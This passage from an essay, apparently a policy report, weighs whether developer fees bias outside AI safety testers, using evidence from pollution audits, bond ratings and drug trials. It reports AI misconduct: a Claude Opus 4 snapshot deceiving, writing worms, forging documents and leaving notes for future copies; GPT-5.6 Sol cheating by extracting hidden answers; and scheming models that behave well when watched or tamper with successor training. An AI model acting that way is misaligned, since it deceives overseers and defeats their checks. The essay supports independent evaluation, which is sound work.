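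None of the three organizations that charge appears to have grown on testing fees alone. Epoch depends mostly on donors. Apollo turned to investors to fund its products and still uses philanthropy for some of its research. Irregular had raised many times its annual revenue. METR has raised large sums without charging any developer. There is little sign so far that fees can replace other funding, though they can clearly supplement it.

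A tester that depends on fees to grow also expands into the work clients will buy. Hobbhahn concedes that market feedback harms some safety work, including theory and most research on AI governance, because nobody has a business reason to pay for it. A developer has more reason to pay for a test that helps it ship a product than for an investigation of its own internal use of AI, like the one behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report*. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses the term "evaluator capture" for the danger that dependence on revenue from developers will make evaluations less informative to everyone else.

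A third argument for charging is that a paying client signs a contract, which gives the tester enforceable rights. A tester working informally has to accept whatever access the developer gives it, and the 2023 pilots show how little such an arrangement can deliver. A developer that has paid for a result also has a reason to supply what the tester needs to produce it.

A contract doesn't require a fee. In general, each side must give or promise something of value, and access in return for confidentiality can be enough. Transluce's unpaid agreement with OpenAI has written terms on access, publication and disputes. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But OpenAI decides on any request for more access, and Transluce can't publish results about models that exist only inside the company. A fee might have led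 to better terms, but not necessarily.

Written terms also leave room for argument. In early December 2026, Apollo Research complained publicly about its own pilot inside OpenAI. Its head of research, Alexander Meinke, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. A tester could in theory sue, but that would make the developer less likely to invite it back. A right to describe the limits publicly is easier to use, and Apollo had secured one.

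The argument from contracts is therefore an argument for good written terms. The argument that developers should pay is stronger, but it supports direct fees mainly as a stopgap.

### What the contracts are worth

Readers can learn how much donors give to some testers, but seldom how much developers pay. Epoch reports most large donations to the dollar but lists its work for developers without amounts. It may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000, so a listed client usually has a contract of at least that size. Irregular doesn't state how much of its "millions" comes from developers rather than governments and other customers. Apollo explains how it sets its fees but doesn't disclose them, and it announced its seed round without stating how much it raised.

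The best-documented prices are zero, for METR's evaluations and Transluce's pilot. The billion-dollar figures that Anthropic and Accenture announced are planned investments in capacity, not the price of an evaluation.

Readers need the missing figures, not just the fact that a developer paid, because a tester's incentive to keep a client depends on that client's share of its income. A $500,000 contract for a year of testing would equal about 2% of the grant that Epoch received from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. The same contract would provide a sixth of the year's income for a company with $3 million in revenue, and losing it might force the company to dismiss staff.

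Developers and testers may have good commercial reasons to keep prices private, since a tester that reveals one client's price weakens its bargaining position with the next. A tester could instead publish what share of its income comes from developers, stating, for example, that no single developer provides more than a tenth.

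## How a fee could change a finding, and the evidence that it does

Knowing a client's share of a tester's income is useful only if that income can change what the tester reports. It could do so in several ways, and a remedy that prevents one often doesn't prevent the others.

The most innocent way a fee could change a finding is through the developer's choice of tester. Testers differ in how suspicious they are, how long they keep looking for a problem and how much evidence they want before they call a model dangerous. A developer can pick the more relaxed ones, who will then report exactly what they believe. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* bases its warning on the years before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid credit rating agencies to grade their securities, and a bank that couldn't get the top grade from one agency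 went to another. Three agencies dominated that market, so having only a few AI testers to choose from doesn't do much to prevent the same behavior.

A developer can invite a lenient unpaid tester as easily as it can hire a lenient paid one, so selection can affect findings even without a fee. The same paper observes that developers control the terms of outside testing whether they commission and pay for it or merely agree to it.

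Developers can also choose which results to publish. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* reports that before releasing Llama 4, Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would still be about two standard deviations above the average. Publishing only that score would overstate the model's performance, even if the people running the leaderboard were scrupulous.

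The prospect of future contracts gives testers a reason to be lenient. Those contracts needn't come from the same client, since a reputation for leniency can attract others.

A tester can also lean toward its client without intending to. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* describes an experiment in which researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how dangerous certain offenders were, using the same four files and the same two standard scoring instruments. The researchers led some experts to believe they were working for the prosecution and others that they were working for the defense. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores. The researchers assigned the sides at random, so lawyers picking sympathetic experts can't explain the difference.

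According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, not every expert showed the bias, and one of the researchers, Murrie, said that most people in this work try to be objective. Every expert in the experiment was paid, and only the side they thought they were working for differed. Feeling that one works for a side may therefore be enough to shift a judgment. If so, an unpaid tester that sees a developer as its partner isn't safe from bias either. Courtrooms encourage experts to take sides more openly than AI testing does, so the effect could be weaker among AI testers.

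A developer that reviews a draft report can suggest softer wording after the testing is over. Suppose a model deceives its user in 12 of 100 trials. The report could give that figure, or it could describe the model as honest in the large majority of trials. Both descriptions are true, but they will leave a hurried reader with different impressions.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows how fees and access combine in the repeat-business incentive. All the numbers in it are invented.

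Imagine a tester that has found something serious in a developer's model and could soften its report. On a purely selfish view, it gains by softening if

d × (F + A) > q × L

Here d is the added chance of losing the client if the report is frank, F is the value of future fees from that client, and A is the value of future access to its models. The chance that someone exposes the softening is q, and L is what the tester would then lose, mostly in reputation and other work.

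If d is 0.3, q is 0.1 and L is $4 million, the expected cost of softening is $400,000. The expected gain depends on what the tester receives from the developer.

| Tester | Future fees (F) | Future access (A) | Expected gain from softening | Expected cost | Does softening pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges fees | $1.8m | $1m | $0.84m | $0.40m | Yes |
| Refuses fees | $0 | $1m | $0.30m | $0.40m | No |
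| Refuses fees, values access more | $0 | $2m | $0.60m | $0.40m | Yes |

In this example, refusing fees removes one tester's reason to soften its report. But it removes only F, and the third tester still gains from softening. Some fees are also too small to create the problem. If access is worth $1 million, a tester gains from softening only when future fees exceed about $333,000.

Other remedies would change the other terms in the formula. Brundage has suggested that developers pay auditors but not select them, which would bring d toward zero, so that access would matter as little as fees. Checking reports more often would raise q, the chance of exposure. The paid tester in the table would stop gaining from softening if q rose from 10% to just over 21%. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that when clients pay auditors directly, publishing the terms of the audit may improve its quality.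 Publishing them would also raise q slightly by giving outsiders more to check.

In AI testing, q is probably low. Few outsiders can repeat a test on an unreleased model, whereas a factory's neighbors can smell its smoke. By the time outsiders can test the model, the developer may have changed it. Even a tester who is caught can often claim an honest disagreement over method.

The formula assumes a tester who weighs gains against losses, so it leaves out unconscious bias and the selection of lenient testers. It also leaves out conscience, which stops many people from softening a report even when doing so would pay. And d isn't always positive, since a developer that wants its safeguards attacked may drop testers who find nothing.

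### What changed the reports of pollution auditors

The strongest evidence that a tester's terms can change its findings comes from a two-year randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to run the trial across 473 plants, most of them textile factories, and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

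Under the existing rules, each plant hired and paid a private firm to measure its pollution three times a year and report to the regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could lose it for filing false reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, when a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

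To check the auditors' reports, the researchers sent engineering colleges to repeat the measurements without warning. Auditors had reported that 93% of plants complied with the limit on suspended particles, a common air pollutant, but the repeat measurements found 59% of plants over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

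For about half the plants, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the cost of a proper audit and left a small profit.
- They had a fifth of the readings repeated by an independent team.
- In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the repeats.

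The new terms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some misreporting remained, since 39% of auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings. Pollution also fell, mostly at the dirtiest plants, presumably because their owners expected the regulator to learn their true pollution levels.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of terms at once. Their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new terms than at plants under the old ones. The same firms reported differently under different incentives, so replacing bad auditors with good ones can't explain the gap.

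The trial changed four things together, and Duflo and colleagues say they can't separate the effects, so it doesn't prove that clients shouldn't pay. Their other evidence suggests that checking mattered as well as the source of the money. When accuracy pay began in the second year, reported pollution at plants under the new terms rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, with no matching rise elsewhere. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the old terms if an independent team had recently checked one of their other plants. Neither finding comes from random assignment, so both are weaker evidence than the main result.

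Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even if a central pool paid them. If nobody repeated the measurements, a plant could bribe its auditor. Refusing fees, as METR does, is a much smaller reform than the one that worked in Gujarat, because the developer still decides which testers to invite and usually nobody repeats the tests.

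The bonus in Gujarat depended on whether the auditor's measurement matched a second, independent one, not on whether the plant passed, so it differs from the contingent fees that AI testers reject. The idea is hard to copy in AI testing because there is seldom a second measurement.

Gujarat's auditors were also an extreme case. They sold small factories cheap audits that the law required and hardly anyone expected to read. AI testers publish under their own names and explain their methods to a critical audience. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply in other industries. The trial shows that the terms on which testers are hired can badly corrupt their work and that better terms can undo much of the harm, but it is not an estimate of how biased a typical AI tester is.

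### Whether a kinder finding is a worse one

Until July 1974, the credit rating agency Standard & Poor's earned its money from the investors who read its bond ratings. It then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's had done four years earlier. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses Moody's as a benchmark, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

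While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose until the gap disappeared. A change in bond quality can't explain why the gap closed, because both agencies were rating the same bonds.

The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. It saved the typical issuer about $51,000 a year in interest, in 1974 dollars. Jiang and colleagues found the rise only where the conflict of interest was greater, in bonds that probably brought in larger fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. If Standard & Poor's had just become more optimistic about the economy, its ratings should have risen more evenly.

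The study shows that ratings became more favorable, but more favorable ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same change and found that after an agency began charging issuers, its ratings became better and earlier predictors of default relative to those of agencies that investors paid. A contract may encourage a company to share information with its rating agency that it wouldn't otherwise share. If so, some of the higher ratings reflected better knowledge of the company.

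The two interpretations can both be partly right, and they matter for AI because a paying client may also share more information with the tester. If a paid tester reports less danger than an unpaid one, it may be biased, or it may have learned something reassuring from the developer's staff. Readers can't tell which without some later measure of the truth. Bond researchers can wait to see which companies default, but a warning that an AI model might help someone build a weapon is much harder to check, because the event that would confirm it is one people hope never happens.

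Still, testers can get information without being paid, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report* showed. The possible benefit of a closer relationship is a better reason for deep access than for payment.

Changing the payer can also change the direction of the bias. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that ratings favor investors' interests when investors pay for them. The bias was weaker when the rated company's investors were more sophisticated, apparently because a rater expects them to examine its work. For a tester funded by donations, the equivalent safeguard would be expert readers who question alarming reports as readily as reassuring ones.

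### How sponsors get favorable drug trials

Medicine has the largest body of evidence on payment, because drug companies fund many trials of their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. It was a review for Cochrane, an organization that collects and assesses medical research.

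Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked (margin of error 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 in 100 independent studies favored a drug, about 64 in 100 sponsored ones would. The reviewers rated this evidence as moderate quality. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion, though the evidence for this was weaker. Only four papers had data on harmful side effects, too few to draw a conclusion.

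Lundh and colleagues also compared each study's conclusions with its own results, which is the closest anyone has come to measuring softer wording. The two agreed 0.83 times as often in sponsored studies as in the others. This comparison rests on only six papers, but it fits the suspicion that a sponsor can influence a study's conclusions even when the data are sound.

By the standard checks, the sponsored trials were as well designed as the others, and they were somewhat better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. A clear methods section in an AI tester's report can therefore rule out crude errors, but a sponsor may still have influenced which question the testers asked, what they compared the model with, or which results they put first.

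Nobody assigned sponsors to these studies at random. Companies might mainly fund trials of drugs they have good reason to expect will work, in which case sponsored results would be better even if funding didn't bias them. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids this problem by examining trials that compared the same psychiatric drugs under different sponsors, so the drugs' real merits were the same whoever paid.

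A drug looked 49% better when its own manufacturer had sponsored the trial, according to Drug Discovery News. In one of Oostrom's examples, reported by ScienceBlog, the antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded by Effexor's manufacturer, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

Oostrom found that publication bias, in which disappointing trials are less likely to be published, was an important part of the explanation. She suggests that registering trials in advance may solve the problem, since a registered trial is harder to hide. In drug research, the sponsor usually both pays for the trial and controls whether it is published, so part of what looks like the influence of money may come from the power to withhold results. An AI developer can have that power without paying the tester.

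The sponsorship effect isn't universal. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found the reverse in research on cholesterol drugs done before human trials. One plausible explanation is that a company deciding whether to fund expensive human trials wants accurate results, as an AI developer does when it has its safeguards tested.

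*Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* is only weak evidence against a funding effect. It reviewed 67 trials of additives to infant formula and found no significant link between funding and conclusions, but 32 of the 40 industry trials (80%) reached positive conclusions, compared with 7 of the 11 trials that declared funding from other sources (64%). The first rate is 1.26 times the second, almost the ratio that Lundh and colleagues found for efficacy across medicine. With only 11 trials in the second group, the review could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

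### What AI testing shows so far

No published study appears to compare paid with unpaid testers of frontier AI. The closest is a simulation in an appendix to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, in which an evaluator earns fees from the companies whose models it ranks. The simulation ran for 40 monthly rounds, with language models playing the companies' strategy teams and other roles. Companies could pay for repeated attempts at a benchmark and keep their best score. They also got early hints about how new benchmarks would be scored.

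In both runs with language models, the gap between benchmark scores and users' satisfaction grew slightly when the evaluator charged fees. The researchers don't treat two runs as proof, and on whether the market would become more concentrated, the results went in the opposite direction from those of a larger set of runs with simple fixed rules. More importantly, the researchers built the advantages of paying into the simulation. The simulation shows how selling extra attempts could inflate scores, but it doesn't test whether a paid human expert would write a milder report.

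The best-known harsh verdict from a commercial tester is Apollo Research's assessment of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Before the release, Anthropic contracted with Apollo to assess an early snapshot, a version saved before training was complete. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. The snapshot sometimes tried to write self-propagating computer worms, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, but still advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot, even inside the company.

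Anthropic printed that advice in the system card. Apollo Research also published its own account, *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, with extracts from the tests.

The report also included some reassuring findings. Apollo judged the snapshot worse at sabotaging other AI models than two earlier Claude models were, and not capable enough to cause a catastrophe when it schemed. Anthropic said Apollo's findings largely matched its own. It attributed most of the behavior to a fault it had not yet fixed in the snapshot, which was too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set the model up. Anthropic had accidentally left out a training dataset meant to address this, though it didn't think the omission was the only cause.

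Anthropic also objected that Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost" in most of its tests, and that details such as toy company names made the scenarios artificial. Even so, Anthropic called the increase over its previous model highly concerning. It then released a later version without rerunning Apollo's tests. Anthropic believed, from similar tests of its own, that the final model behaved roughly like others already in use, but readers had to take its word for this.

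Anthropic probably paid for this work, but that isn't certain, so the case doesn't prove that paid testers can be blunt. The system card's phrase "contracted with" establishes an agreement but doesn't mention a fee, and unpaid testers sign agreements too. Apollo Research generally asks for fair market value, but it published that policy six months after the system card, and "generally" allows for exceptions.

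### Why unwelcome findings can't settle the matter

If Anthropic did pay, Apollo's advice would show that a paid evaluator can still criticize, which few people had disputed. It would be much weaker evidence about whether fees make criticism rarer or milder.

The circumstances made it fairly easy for Apollo to be candid. Anthropic had already seen the problem, so Apollo wasn't breaking bad news. The warning concerned a version that Anthropic didn't plan to release, and Anthropic could blame the problem on a fault it was fixing. A striking discovery about scheming also advertises a firm that specializes in tests for scheming. In the worked example's terms, d may have been close to zero. Candor would be harder if the developer disputed a finding about the final model a week before the launch.

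The studies from other fields contain plenty of unwelcome findings too. Gujarat's auditors reported 7% of plants as over the particle limit even under the old, badly corrupted terms. Someone could have cited one of those reports as evidence that the auditors were honest. Two of the 14 trials that Effexor's manufacturer paid for failed to show that its drug was better. Detecting bias requires comparing how often unwelcome findings appear with how often they should, so a single example isn't enough.

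Published examples are also an unrepresentative sample. Outsiders can't count the damaging reports that developers keep from being published, and a report that a tester has softened looks to readers like an ordinary, mildly reassuring one. The well-known cases are those in which the tester spoke up and the developer allowed it, so they will make testers look more willing to criticize developers than they are.

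The same caution applies to testers that charge nothing. METR has criticized Anthropic's risk report, but nobody knows whether it would have written the same criticism if it had been paid. A favorable report from a paid tester also doesn't prove that the fee influenced it, since some models do pass.

Comparing the published reports of paid and unpaid testers would do little to show whether a fee changes findings, because the reports could differ for other reasons. Apollo mostly looks for scheming, while METR has concentrated on what AI agents can do by themselves and how companies control them. Developers also decide which tester sees which model and for how long.

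A fair comparison would give several testers the same model, access and deadline, and randomly choose which of them the developer pays. Such a test would be easier to control for AI than for pollution in one respect, because a developer can give two testers identical copies of a model. In Gujarat, the median repeat visit came ten days after the audit, when the plant might have been running differently.

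An effect of payment would be difficult to detect because a study would need many assessments. If unpaid testers gave a reassuring verdict in half of their assessments, and payment raised this share by the ratio found in drug trials, a study would need roughly 200 paid and 200 unpaid assessments to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That total is about ten times the number that CAISI had reported completing by May 2026.

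A cheaper option would be to adapt the forensic experiment. Researchers could give a large group of qualified reviewers the same records of a model's behavior, tell half that the developer was paying and half that a foundation was, and compare their risk ratings and summaries. This would detect unconscious bias and softer wording, but not the selection of lenient testers. It would capture the incentive to win repeat business only if the reviewers believed that more work might follow.

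## Who sets the scope and the deadline

Paid and unpaid testers seldom work on the same terms, even apart from the fee. The scope of an engagement is the models, risks, questions and methods it covers, and the depth of the tester's access. The deadline is the time between the tester getting access to a model and the developer releasing it. Even an honest tester will report nothing about biological weapons if it has agreed to look only at hacking, and a tester with five days may miss something it would have found in five weeks.

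Whoever pays for a test doesn't always set its terms. Donors cover METR's costs, but METR still can't always choose its own questions or take as long as it needs.

### How the two sides fix the terms

When a developer pays for an evaluation, the contract normally sets the scope, dates and price. The two sides have to be fairly specific because each extra risk or method adds paid staff time. The drawback is that a client can narrow the scope just by buying less. These contracts are rarely public, but the work can move quickly. At the end of 2025, Apollo Research was recruiting an engineer to run evaluation campaigns every couple of weeks on the major developers' models.

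Unpaid testers also sign agreements. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an "unpaid agreement for AI R&D assessment", so the two sides had agreed on the subject in advance. An unpaid tester has some bargaining power because it can turn down a job without losing income, but it can't insist on access that the developer doesn't want to give.

Government testers also have to negotiate, because American developers take part voluntarily. The AI Security Institute's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak (one method of getting past the safeguards on many different requests) for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, OpenAI replied that it had dealt with the problem and that its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed this for the final launch configuration.

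A tester can avoid negotiating scope and deadlines with a developer only if it doesn't need the developer's permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three evaluations of Chinese models (DeepSeek and Qwen) as having "no company involvement". Anyone can download those models, so METR could choose what to test and how long to take. It published its evaluation of DeepSeek-R1 about six weeks after the model came out, too late for a warning to affect the release.

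### Three models that METR tested

OpenAI released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, on April 16, 2025, and METR published its evaluation the same day. Based on what OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute about outside testers of o3, METR had at most about three weeks of continuous access and probably couldn't fine-tune the model.

METR tested o3 on its own collections of software and AI research tasks. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as writing that it did the work "in a relatively short time" and with only simple agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. METR expected more testing effort to yield better performance, so its scores were closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what o3 could do. That limits their use to someone deciding whether the model is too dangerous to release.

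Comparing o3 with older models was also difficult. METR had updated its tasks, so it cautioned that the results weren't directly comparable with its earlier published ones. A commenter on *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* also noticed that METR had apparently let o3 use eight times as many tokens as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

METR had much better access to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model, in June 2026. METR (2026) doesn't give the number of days, but it lists what OpenAI provided:

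- the final version of the model, and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards
- the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers
- a guide to setting up OpenAI's own software for coding agents
- updated answers to questions METR had asked for its *Frontier Risk Report*.

OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company. METR again used its own software tasks, and it chose to focus on what the model could do rather than how well it behaved, because it considered ability the more important limit on catastrophic risk from current models.

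Even so, METR couldn't reliably measure the model's time horizon, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Counting cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting those attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably.

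METR therefore relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. It concluded from these that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research. It also didn't believe that the model met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the model stays below "High", the lower of the policy's two thresholds. METR's conclusion doesn't support that claim, because a model could meet the "High" threshold without meeting the "Critical" one.

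The main obstacle in this case was the state of the testing methods. More time might have helped METR repair its tasks or write new ones, but neither a fee nor a more generous developer would have stopped the model from cheating.

METR had ten business days of API access to Claude Opus 5.5. It tested the model on five tasks, including a restricted version of a popular contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR asked whether using the model would now dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model.

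METR's evaluation of Anthropic's model covered only a few questions, though important ones, and METR called it preliminary. METR wrote that it had not set out to check whether Anthropic was complying with any threshold in Anthropic's own policies, and that it had not assessed the model's alignment.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that the company's internal measures showed no sustained AI-driven doubling in the pace of development. It adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination." That statement may well be accurate, but a hurried reader could mistake it for an outside check on the threshold, which METR had said it wasn't providing.

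### Release dates and fees

Five days before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut its safety testing from months to days. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4 had gone through six months of testing. Evaluators now sometimes had less than a week, which one tester called reckless, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Some outside testers evidently had longer, given what OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute.

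OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests, and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Automation speeds up existing tests more than it helps find dangers nobody has thought of. A tester with less than a week would have to leave out most of the manual probing that the AI Security Institute adds when a model looks worrying.

The short deadlines applied to outside groups and to OpenAI's own staff, who got no more time even though OpenAI pays their entire salaries. The sources in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* blamed competition with Meta, Google and xAI, which would shorten deadlines for every tester regardless of who paid them.

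METR's publication dates follow the developers' schedules too. Its evaluations of GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 5.5 all appeared on the day the developer released the model. Its summary on GPT-5.6 Sol came out on June 26, 2026, the day that, according to R&D World, OpenAI gave the model to a group of "trusted partners". These dates show that METR was working to the developers' schedules, but they don't prove that it was testing until the last minute. An unreleased model is confidential, so METR may have finished earlier and waited to publish.

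The nearest comparison from a tester that usually charges is Apollo Research's 2025 assessment of Claude Opus 4. Even if Anthropic paid for the work, Apollo tested only an early snapshot, not the version customers would use, whereas METR charged nothing and had the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo tested its model early enough for Anthropic to change it.

Unpaid testers don't seem to have had clearly more time or a wider scope than paid ones in tests before a release. There are few cases, and METR is an unusual one because it is the best-known tester in the field. Developers may give it better terms than they would give an obscure group that also works for free.

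The developer owns the model and decides when to release it, so it has the most bargaining power whether or not it pays. In a paid engagement the developer is also the client, and an outsider can't tell whether a short deadline came from its role as owner or as client. That is probably why it seems plausible that the payer sets the terms. In METR's unpaid work, the developer was not a paying client but still controlled the access and the schedule.

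Fees could still influence scope in a way these cases wouldn't reveal. A tester that needs the income may not propose an awkward question, and nobody outside would learn that it had considered one.

### What a contract can secure

Someone who favors fees could reply that a contract secures staff time and timely access in a way that goodwill can't. Testers need a lot of help from a developer's staff, who set up access, explain the company's tools and answer questions. In the weeks before a release, those staff are busy and can put off questions from a tester who is there as a favor. A contract can commit the developer to a number of staff hours and to providing a named version of the model by a certain date. It could also extend the deadline by a day for every day that access is late.

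An unpaid agreement like Transluce's could contain the same clauses, so a fee mainly affects what the tester can do. A tester has to pay its specialists even while they wait for a model, and income from clients lets it keep them available at short notice.

Formal terms can also delay testing, because lawyers can take weeks to agree on a clause and the developer may release the model before they finish. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that it strongly supported trying out ways of working with developers "without the additional friction of a formalized oversight relationship."

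A tester that runs out of time would most want the power to postpone the release. But a developer that pays for ten days of testing hasn't agreed to wait for an eleventh, and a company racing its competitors has little reason to give testers that power.

### Why the final model may be too late

Apollo Research argues that more days with the final model wouldn't solve the problem. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* cites OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, in which the behavior arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. Apollo Research also points out that a misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company long before its release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester can't examine by sending questions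 to a model.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues more narrowly that a scheming model can escape detection in its final version only if it meets two conditions. It must be good at choosing when to misbehave, so that it does nothing blatant while people are watching, and its reasoning must be too obscure for testers to work out what it would do in other circumstances. A model might meet neither condition halfway through training but both by the end. Testers who examined only the final version would then miss evidence that had been easy to see a few weeks earlier.

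Apollo thinks scheming is probably easier to spot during training, but says it is very uncertain about this. It also has a commercial interest, since it intends to carry out such assessments itself. But the argument doesn't depend on Apollo's motives, and METR, which has no such interest, reached a related conclusion. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehaved less, METR would worry that they had only learned to avoid getting caught. It wrote that a traditional test before release can't settle this, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

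Apollo proposes three kinds of access, each of which would bring something new into scope:

- In a checkpoint evaluation, the tester examines versions of the model saved during training. The developer can run the tester's questions itself and return the answers, but Apollo prefers direct access because testers can then follow up on what they find.
- In a data inspection, the tester also sees what the model learned from, including the tasks on which it earned rewards. This can show whether training rewarded scheming, or whether the model schemes only in artificial tests.
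- In a process review, the developer shares a record of what went wrong during training and what it did in response.

A process review of Claude Opus 4 could have shown how Anthropic repaired the fault that it blamed for most of the early snapshot's behavior. Such a repair can be sensible, but Apollo Research warns that a developer who repeatedly finds bad reasoning and trains the model on better examples may end up with a model that only looks better. Someone who sees only the snapshot or only the finished model can't tell whether the repairs fixed the problem or hid it.

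Developers have good reason to hesitate, because training data and methods are among their most valuable secrets and a tester can't forget an important trick once it has learned it. Apollo suggests starting with an old training run, or with only the data used between two neighboring checkpoints that behave very differently. It also argues that developers would have less reason to cut this kind of testing short. Testers can study a training run while it is still going on, whereas a test of the final model delays the release for as long as it lasts.

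Testing during training can't replace testing at the end, because the public uses the finished model and late changes can introduce new faults.

### What longer engagements change

METR's deeper work in 2026 was mostly not tied to a model release. In March, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and had found several new weaknesses. In October, it described a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out with someone from Redwood Research, another safety research group. Three weeks is about the longest that anyone had with o3, but these testers were studying the companies' defenses, which still matter after a particular model is out of date.

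METR's work at Anthropic that autumn allows a rough before-and-after comparison. In September, METR had ten business days and five tasks to judge whether AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's research. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had access to the company's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI.

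This estimate doesn't strictly contradict Anthropic's September statement that it had seen no sustained doubling due to AI, because part of the speed-up had other causes. But it is far less reassuring, and METR could hardly have made it from five tasks. METR evaluated Anthropic both times and took no fee for either piece of work. The difference was in what Anthropic let METR see, though the second piece of work also came later. Readers can't check the estimate closely because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

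Longer engagements are still limited to what the developer agrees to. The three-week exercise at Anthropic covered only a subset of its monitoring and security systems. OpenAI's terms for METR's part in its pilot, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), let METR set its own priorities, but only within one training run and the access and resources the two sides have agreed on. Testers inside a company have more to ask for than testers with ten days of access to a model, so the developer can also refuse more. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements "may not amount to much" if testers lack access or resources, or if developers give their findings little weight when making decisions.

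## Who controls what is published

A tester that spends weeks inside a company sees far more confidential material than one that only sends questions to a model. This gives the developer more reason to restrict what the tester publishes, so publication terms matter most when the tester has the most access.

### From private reports to free publication

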